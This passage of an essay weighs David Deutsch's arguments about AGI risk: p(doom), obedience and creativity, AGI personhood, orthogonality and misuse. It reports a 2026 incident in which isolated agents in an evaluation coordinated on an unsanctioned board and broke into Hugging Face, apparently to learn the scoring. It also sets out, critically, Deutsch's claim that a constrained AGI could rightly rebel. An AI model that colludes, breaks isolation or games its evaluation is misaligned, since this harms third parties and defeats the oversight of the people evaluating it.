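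Better thinking can reduce the number of experiments a project needs, though it can't make each experiment run faster. A research project might take ten days, with five spent thinking and coding and five spent waiting for results. If AI made the thinking and coding instantaneous, the project would take five days, and more intelligence could shorten it further only by reducing the waiting. If better choices of experiment halved the waiting, the project would take two and a half days. Deutsch is therefore right that experiments limit the speed of research, but people could lose control of research that went four times as fast well before it reached any physical limit.

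### What a p(doom) is for

A person's p(doom) is their subjective probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Deutsch told Walker that asking people for this number is a trap. Answering zero breaks the rules of Bayesian reasoning, in which people adjust their degrees of belief as evidence comes in, because no evidence can change a belief that starts at exactly zero. Anyone who gives another number has already lost the argument, because the questioner will say that even one in a million is far too high for the end of civilisation, and that any sacrifice is justified to avoid an infinite loss.

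A small chance of extinction justifies unlimited sacrifice only if extinction is infinitely bad. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If a government spent ten million dollars to prevent each one, which is roughly what American regulators consider worthwhile, it would spend 80 billion dollars, a large but finite sum.

Deutsch's worry has more force against people who also count future generations. If the future could hold a million times as many people as are alive today, the same tiny probability carries an expected loss of eight billion lives, so even a finite loss could justify almost any measure. If the loss is treated as infinite, the argument supports neither side, because halting AI also has some chance of causing extinction, for instance by delaying a defence against a plague, and that chance would count as infinitely bad too.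 Deutsch told Sana that slowing down progress would be a catastrophe.

People who give high numbers don't always demand that everything stop, either. The safety researcher David Dalrymple, interviewed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, puts his p(doom) at 5%, which is 50,000 times Deutsch's example. His research programme calls for AI systems that increasingly design their own successors, in ways meant to cultivate wisdom.

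Deutsch's deeper objection is that these numbers describe what is in somebody's head. He thinks the real probability is unknowable because the outcome depends on knowledge that people haven't created yet, just as nobody in 1900 could have guessed the role of uranium. When Söderström asked where humanity would be in a few million years, he said he couldn't predict one year ahead, but then said that if humanity survived a million years without becoming a static society, it would definitely have conquered the galaxy.

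Pinker defended attaching numbers to beliefs. He had been following the price of a one-dollar bet that Harvard's president would have to resign by the end of the year, and the price responded sensibly to events. He also cited research by Philip Tetlock and others on political forecasting, in which people who assign explicit probabilities and revise them regularly forecast better than pundits who have big ideas. To forecast a terrorist attack, for example, they start from the number of attacks in recent years and adjust for new information. Good forecasters are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time. Pinker thought stating a number also guards against mistakes such as being swayed by a vivid story.

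Deutsch explained all this in terms of knowledge, saying that prediction markets pay people who know something others don't. He thought he had such knowledge when he once bought Apple shares while everyone expected the company to go bankrupt. He doubted that betting produces mental hygiene, since roulette doesn't seem to. He also said that pundits are a weak comparison group, because anyone with a deep explanation of the markets would be getting rich instead of writing for *The Guardian*.

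Pinker has the stronger argument about ordinary forecasts, but his evidence doesn't apply to extinction. Tetlock could score his forecasters because they answered many questions whose outcomes soon became known. Nobody will ever have a track record of predicting human extinction, and nobody who bet on it could collect. Pinker partly conceded this when he said that in cases of "spectacular ignorance" people are in effect picking numbers at random.

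Calibrated forecasts can still help with intermediate steps, such as how soon AI will do a given kind of research. Deutsch made such a forecast when he said that language models would not prove the Riemann conjecture "or anything like it". If he had given a probability, people could now judge how wrong he was.

### The urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white and do little harm, but a black one would destroy the civilisation that drew it, and if people keep drawing they may eventually draw one. In the Patel interview Deutsch replied that every white ball "reduces the number of black balls in the jar", because knowledge gained from one invention helps defend against others. He said that for the past two million years an asteroid ten kilometres wide would have been the end of us, but now it would just mean higher taxes.

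The example is too optimistic, because the asteroid whose orbit NASA changed in 2022 was only about 160 metres wide. The general point is still good, because Bostrom's picture treats the balls as independent of each other, whereas inventions affect one another.

But a beneficial invention can also make a catastrophic one easier to discover. Patel raised Tyler Cowen's worry that destruction costs much less than construction, and asked what happens when a new bomb costs $60,000. Deutsch said civilisation has been getting safer throughout its history. He did not believe people in 2022 had the technology to end it even if they tried, because some would survive and resolve never to do it again. His reply answers Cowen's worry for the weapons of 2022, but not for weapons yet to be invented.

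Deutsch's optimism is the belief that people can solve their problems. He does not claim that they will, or that we are safe. He told Patel that the next ball could be the black one, though he thinks all arguments that it *will* be are fallacious. In Sana he said that there is "no upper limit to the size of error we can make", and that every creative society before the Enlightenment destroyed itself by impeding its own ability to solve problems.

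Deutsch also accepts that the order of discoveries matters. When Patel asked about research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, Deutsch said it might be reasonable to work on more secure laboratories first, and called the choice of what to discover first a scheduling problem. Patel then asked whether such research could stop until the laboratories met a certain standard. Deutsch said this would be reasonable in principle, but he was very suspicious of making all laboratories stop because he doubted that anyone would choose the right standard.

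## Obedience, moral values and safety research

A fast AGI would be dangerous only if it had a reason to do harm or no reason to avoid it. Most alignment researchers hope to prevent this by building systems that keep to the goals and limits people intend. Deutsch thinks nobody can do that to an AGI, and that trying is the most likely way to turn one against us.

### Why he thinks creativity rules out obedience

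In Walker, Deutsch told Pinker that a creative system "can't be obedient", because creativity and obedience contradict each other. He argued that nobody in 1900 could have foreseen the role of uranium in generating electricity, and that the same is true of every other route to a solution. If a designer limits what a machine can think about, the answer will sooner or later lie outside those limits. He added that winning the Second World War turned out to need pure mathematics and crossword-solving. Deutsch thinks that even the small advances a restricted machine might make always run into a dead end.

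Pinker asked why a machine with unlimited knowledge would also need unlimited goals. A thermostat has a goal in the sense that it works to bring the temperature to the one set on the dial. Deutsch replied that a thermostat isn't creative. A creative machine working on electricity in 1900 would have to choose between steam engines, electrochemistry and solar energy. It would need values to make that choice, and if it couldn't change them, it would get stuck once it had explored everything they allowed.

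This doesn't prove as much as Deutsch needs. A machine that gives up on steam and tries solar energy has changed its mind about the means, but it may still want exactly what its owners asked for. Pinker said that people could set a machine the problem of finding a new melody or cure, and that it would not want to get up and walk around unless somebody had programmed that in. Human researchers often work this way. A chemist at a drug company can have an idea nobody foresaw and still follow the laboratory's safety rules.

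Deutsch could answer that the chemist follows the rules because she agrees with them, and might stop agreeing. That is true, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can *guarantee* the obedience of a creative mind. Alignment researchers would mostly accept this, since it is one of their worries.

The 2026 proofs are also hard to reconcile with the stronger claim. OpenAI's models found a new construction for the Unique Games Conjecture while working on a problem that mathematicians had posed long before. Either finding the construction combined creativity with obedience, or it did not involve creativity. If Deutsch says it did not involve creativity, he needs a reason other than that the models did what people wanted.

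### Persons, slaves and revolts

Deutsch concludes that if an AGI can think anything a person can, it is a person. He told Cowen that there is no fundamental difference between humans and AGIs, any more than between men and women or between adults and children. He therefore considers it literal slavery to make AGIs perform huge computations for us. In his 2024 conversation with Naval, he said that an AGI must own the computer it runs on, because otherwise it doesn't own its own body. He expects that the rule of one person, one vote will have to change once AGIs can copy themselves, but he thinks this is manageable, since children and recent immigrants have human rights even though they can't vote.

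Deutsch told Cowen that his main worry is that developers will install code that cuts off a line of thought whenever it looks dangerous, for example when the AGI starts to wonder how many paperclips it could make that day. This would make the AGI far less creative, and whatever creativity it had left would be as dangerous as before. It would also have a legitimate moral reason to rebel. Deutsch thinks a slave revolt is the most plausible way for AGI to cause a disaster, though he guesses we won't make the mistake that leads to it.

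Cowen said that most people find it hard not to pursue sex, status or food, and asked whether it would be acceptable to leave AGIs no more enslaved to their preferences than nature has left us. Deutsch said it would, but denied that nature has enslaved us. He pointed to the martyrs in Oxford who chose to die at the stake rather than concede a point that almost nobody cares about today.

Deutsch concedes a lot by answering "yes" to Cowen. If strong inborn inclinations are compatible with freedom, a developer could give an AGI a strong inclination to care about people without enslaving it. What many alignment researchers want is closer to this than to a censor that deletes thoughts.

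Pinker asked why a machine would mind being a slave. Slave-owners falsely claimed that their slaves were happy and had no desire for autonomy, but Pinker thought this could be true of a machine whose makers had not given it human desires. Deutsch answered that he wouldn't call such a machine general. Their disagreement is therefore again about whether creativity requires revisable goals.

Pinker also doubted that an AGI would have to feel anything. Deutsch said that if somebody replaced your neurons with silicon chips one at a time, you wouldn't notice. Pinker replied that an observer wouldn't notice, but that for you it might be like falling asleep, until you were subjectively dead while your body went on talking. Deutsch called this dualism, the view that there is a mind in addition to the physical processes. Pinker said the extra ingredient might just be the material brains are made of,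 and that he didn't think anyone could ever settle the question. Neither of them thinks shutting down ChatGPT is murder, in Deutsch's case because it isn't creative.

An AGI's rights may well depend on whether it is conscious, but the risk of a revolt does not. A system that feels nothing could still treat its restrictions as obstacles and work around them. Deutsch accepted something close to this when Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, asked him about a superintelligence with no consciousness. He said that even such a system would need a morality, because it would have to decide what to do.

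Deutsch's view of persons also rules out one way of making an AGI. In the Patel interview he said that producing one by simulating the evolution of humans from pre-human ancestors would be "the greatest crime in history". Patel asked why the programmers couldn't stop the simulation as soon as a general intelligence appeared. Deutsch thinks they would be too late, because he believes the earliest people used their creativity to acquire one another's culture. On that view, the simulation would contain generations of suffering people before any of them did anything inventive.

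This argument relies on his guess about how creativity evolved and on another guess, which he mentioned to Cowen, that the capacity to suffer probably comes with the capacity to explain. If both are right, a training process could also produce people without anybody noticing. Deutsch sees no sign of AGI in present systems, but by his account a lack of visible inventiveness would not rule it out.

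### Bringing up an AGI

Deutsch wants people to raise AGIs instead of controlling them. He told Pinker that fitting creative people into a stable society is an ancient problem, and that most societies solved it by destroying creativity. In his view, the Enlightenment solved it better through what Popper called traditions of criticism, lasting customs and institutions that let people challenge existing ideas. He credits the institutions that surround voting with preventing 51% of voters from taxing the other 49% into starvation. Opponents of democracy once had a seemingly conclusive argument that this would happen.

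Deutsch thinks that creating an AGI without giving it the means to join our society as a person would be a crime against both the AGI and humanity. He says that giving it those means is the only known way to stop something with its abilities from becoming immoral. This works very well on humans, since by his estimate at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. He expects it to work better with AGIs, because their makers will have a stake in society's survival and will know they are doing something new. He also wants to change the law, including education law, before anyone creates an AGI.

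One in 100 million is about 80 of the people now alive. There are far more murderers than that, so Deutsch must mean people who endanger society as a whole. But upbringing is only part of the reason there are so few of them, because most people who would like to do enormous harm have no way of doing it. An AGI with a fast computer might have a way.

The estimate also treats children as separate cases. Suppose each AGI had a 1% chance of being dangerous. If people raised a billion separately, about ten million would be dangerous, and the other 990 million could help to stop them. If a company raised one and made a billion copies, there would be a 99% chance that none were dangerous and a 1% chance that all were. The copies would diverge as they learned different things, but each would start with any flaw the original had. Deutsch told Naval that copying won't be explosive because every copy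 needs hardware that somebody has to buy. That would slow the spread of a flaw, but it wouldn't make the copies more varied.

Deutsch's theory of learning also limits what upbringing can do. If learners have to work ideas out for themselves, parents can offer a child good values but can't transfer them directly. He told Naval that people still become criminals even though the whole weight of society is directed towards preventing it. The same would apply to an AGI, so Deutsch's remedy isn't guaranteed to work, and he doesn't claim that it is.

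### Can a clever mind keep a terrible goal?

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The standard illustration is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses everything on Earth as raw material. Pinker put a version of the thesis to Deutsch, citing the philosopher David Hume for the idea that a system's goals are independent of how well it reasons. Pinker finds the paperclip scenario preposterous, but his idea of a contented slave depends on the same principle.

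Deutsch told Harris that the paperclip story assumes morality is a hierarchy, with each value resting on a deeper one, down to a foundation that nothing can change. He thinks no knowledge has this structure. People are born with desires and aversions and immediately start to change them. Some choose celibacy, and parachutists turn an inborn fear of heights into a thrill. Harris added that hardly any man spends his life donating to sperm banks, even though that would best spread his genes. According to Deutsch, an AGI would start with our morality and make changes that it thought were improvements.

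*First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, which seems to date from early 2021, is the most detailed response to this line of thought. Its author, Eli, runs training workshops and belongs to the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. He addresses critical rationalists, who share Deutsch's Popperian outlook, rather than Deutsch himself. Eli accepts much of their case, including that an AGI's goals would be ideas like any others and that it would criticise and change them. He also says it would be abhorrent to lock his own present values into an AGI, but he still thinks the default outcome is human extinction.

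Eli asks what happens when somebody criticises a goal. A student who wonders whether to become a doctor might criticise that goal by considering how happy it would make him, how many lives he would save and how much he would earn. Each of these criticisms appeals to something else he wants. If a friend told him to spend his life painting things orange because the world would then contain more orange things, he would ignore the advice even though the reasoning was valid. He can also question his wish to earn money, but only by appealing to another value, such as security.

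Some sets of goals therefore lead whoever holds them to reject changes to them. Eli suggests that most people with a high sex drive would refuse a pill that removed it, and that most asexual people would refuse one that gave them a sex drive. Both groups are free to think about the choice. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser could consider any goal and reject nearly all of them because adopting them wouldn't lead to more paperclips. Eli concludes that trying to persuade the machine would be futile, even though it is free to change its mind.

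This is a good answer to the claim that only a censored mind could keep a fixed goal. It is also relevant to the parachutist, who has presumably overcome the fear of heights because of other human desires, perhaps for excitement or admiration. Eli lists loneliness, empathy, a sense of fairness and the desire to be liked among the evolved human dispositions that moral arguments draw on. An AGI might have none of these, whereas a teenager who rejects everything her parents believe still has most of them.

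Harris similarly objected that people might not design an AGI to resemble us, and Deutsch replied, "We have no culture other than ours." His reply is somewhat persuasive for systems trained on human writing, which take in far more of our culture than any newborn has. But such a system could know what people value without valuing it too.

Eli's account leaves out that people's goals also change in ways they never evaluate. New parents, for example, find that they care about things that used to bore them. A paperclip maximiser's values might drift too, but they could drift anywhere, and Deutsch needs a reason to expect them to move towards something we could live with.

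One possible reason for Deutsch's view that AGIs will be no more dangerous than humans is moral convergence, the idea that minds which keep correcting their errors will end up with similar values wherever they begin. Deutsch does believe in moral progress. He told Harris that people from 20,000 years ago might find parts of our society horrible "when in fact they aren't." But convergence would protect people only if an AGI discovered the moral truth before it did serious damage, and then acted on it. The host of *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* was puzzled by Deutsch's view and spent more than an hour of the interview on moral questions, including whether moral arguments always change what people do, whether an AGI's starting values matter, and what Hitler implies about the orthogonality thesis.

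Deutsch's position allows for people like Hitler, who had ordinary human dispositions and grew up in a part of Europe with advanced science and a rich culture. That background makes Hitler a hard case for anyone who thinks that reason and culture reliably improve values. Deutsch told Patel that both humans and AGIs can be evil, and he told Harris that he was not relying on "some magical force for good". He said that our culture has mechanisms to stop people from carrying out terrible projects, but that they aren't perfect.

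Harris then asked whether any deep principle prevents someone from building the nightmare machine. Deutsch said no, and distinguished between what must be so and what "is available to us if we play our cards right." This is a large concession, because alignment researchers also think that a good outcome is possible but not guaranteed, so the dispute is about which precautions would work. His answer is also hard to reconcile with what he told Pinker seven years later, that a machine with fixed goals wouldn't be general. The two statements are consistent if a paperclip maximiser would eventually get stuck for lack of new ideas, but it could do a great deal of harm before then.

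### Cars and starships

Walker asked whether the world had enough safety researchers, citing an estimate of one for every 300 people working on AI or machine learning. Pinker thought that every AI researcher should be a safety researcher. He said brakes and a steering wheel aren't safety features that engineers add to a car, because doing what the driver wants is part of what a car is. Deutsch agreed about AI, but said that an AGI safety researcher today is like a starship safety researcher, because nobody knows what technology starships will use or what could go wrong with it.

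Deutsch considers AI safety a different and "much more boring" subject. With driverless cars, the public argues about whether they should kill ten or a hundred times fewer people than ordinary cars, and engineers build to the agreed standard. He thinks people can reasonably object to a car that is safer on average but sometimes kills in a particularly horrible way. But he sees nothing deep in any of this. No technology is completely safe, and a steam locomotive killed a member of parliament at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1830.

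Deutsch's starship comparison is less discouraging for AGI safety research than he makes it sound. People can predict that dust will be a problem for a starship close to the speed of light without knowing how its engine works. Similarly, they can already think about what happens when somebody copies a mind or runs it very fast. Deutsch himself is doing AGI safety research, by any ordinary standard, when he advises people not to shackle AGIs and to reform the law before they arrive.

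A harder test of his account of AI safety came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, METR, an independent evaluator, published its investigation of the break-in, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

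Deutsch would presumably not call these agents AGIs, and nothing about their apparent motive suggests a slave revolt. He could say that the engineers had built a faulty product and should fix it, as they would a car. But a car with faulty brakes doesn't look for a way around the barrier at the end of the test track, or join hundreds of other cars to get through it. Developers train this behaviour into agents without writing it line by line, so they can't simply agree on a standard and implement it. The case shows that a system can depart from its makers' intentions in resourceful ways without being a person, a possibility that Deutsch's division between obedient tools and disobedient people leaves little room for. It doesn't show that such systems will cause a catastrophe, and Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, interviewed a sceptic who still rejected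 the doomers' arguments after the year's rogue-agent incidents.

### Danger without a rebellion

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks both sides pay too much attention to whether AI will rebel. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the basic danger is the power that artificial superintelligence would bring, whoever used it. He isn't replying to Deutsch, but his argument applies even if Deutsch is right about everything else in this section.

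Nielsen asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of killing most of humanity. Nobody knows of one, but a deep understanding of nature tends to bring dangers as well as benefits. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but it also helped produce nuclear weapons. Superintelligence might make discoveries in a few years that would otherwise have taken centuries, and allow people who now lack the skill to use them.

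Some of those people exist. Some leaders of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 members by the mid-1990s, were trying to bring about the apocalypse. The cult killed dozens of people, but according to a historian whom Nielsen quotes, the police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would increase the supply of "apocalyptic competence".

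Nielsen doesn't think that alignment removes this danger. One company's model may refuse to help, but armies, open-source groups and criminals can build or modify others. He even thinks that much alignment work makes the danger worse by speeding up dangerous capabilities. Training on human feedback, for example, made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, which helped to start the race towards superintelligence. Deutsch worries instead that alignment will hold back the growth of knowledge.

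Nielsen's argument also weakens Deutsch's hope that people will keep up with AGIs by augmenting themselves, since augmented people would also be better at finding recipes for ruin. Nielsen most respects the reply that societies have usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared, and would have superintelligence to help them. He expects this to work for a while, but doubts whether institutions can adapt quickly enough when some weapons are much easier to build than to defend against.

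Deutsch has more confidence in institutions, but he told Harris that in some ways knowledge "need only be misused once to end the whole project of humanity." He could also argue that disobedience is an advantage here, because an AGI with a conscience would refuse to help a cult, whereas a perfectly obedient tool would comply. That would protect everyone only if every AGI capable of helping refused. At the rate Deutsch estimates for children, a billion separately raised AGIs would include about ten that were a serious danger themselves.
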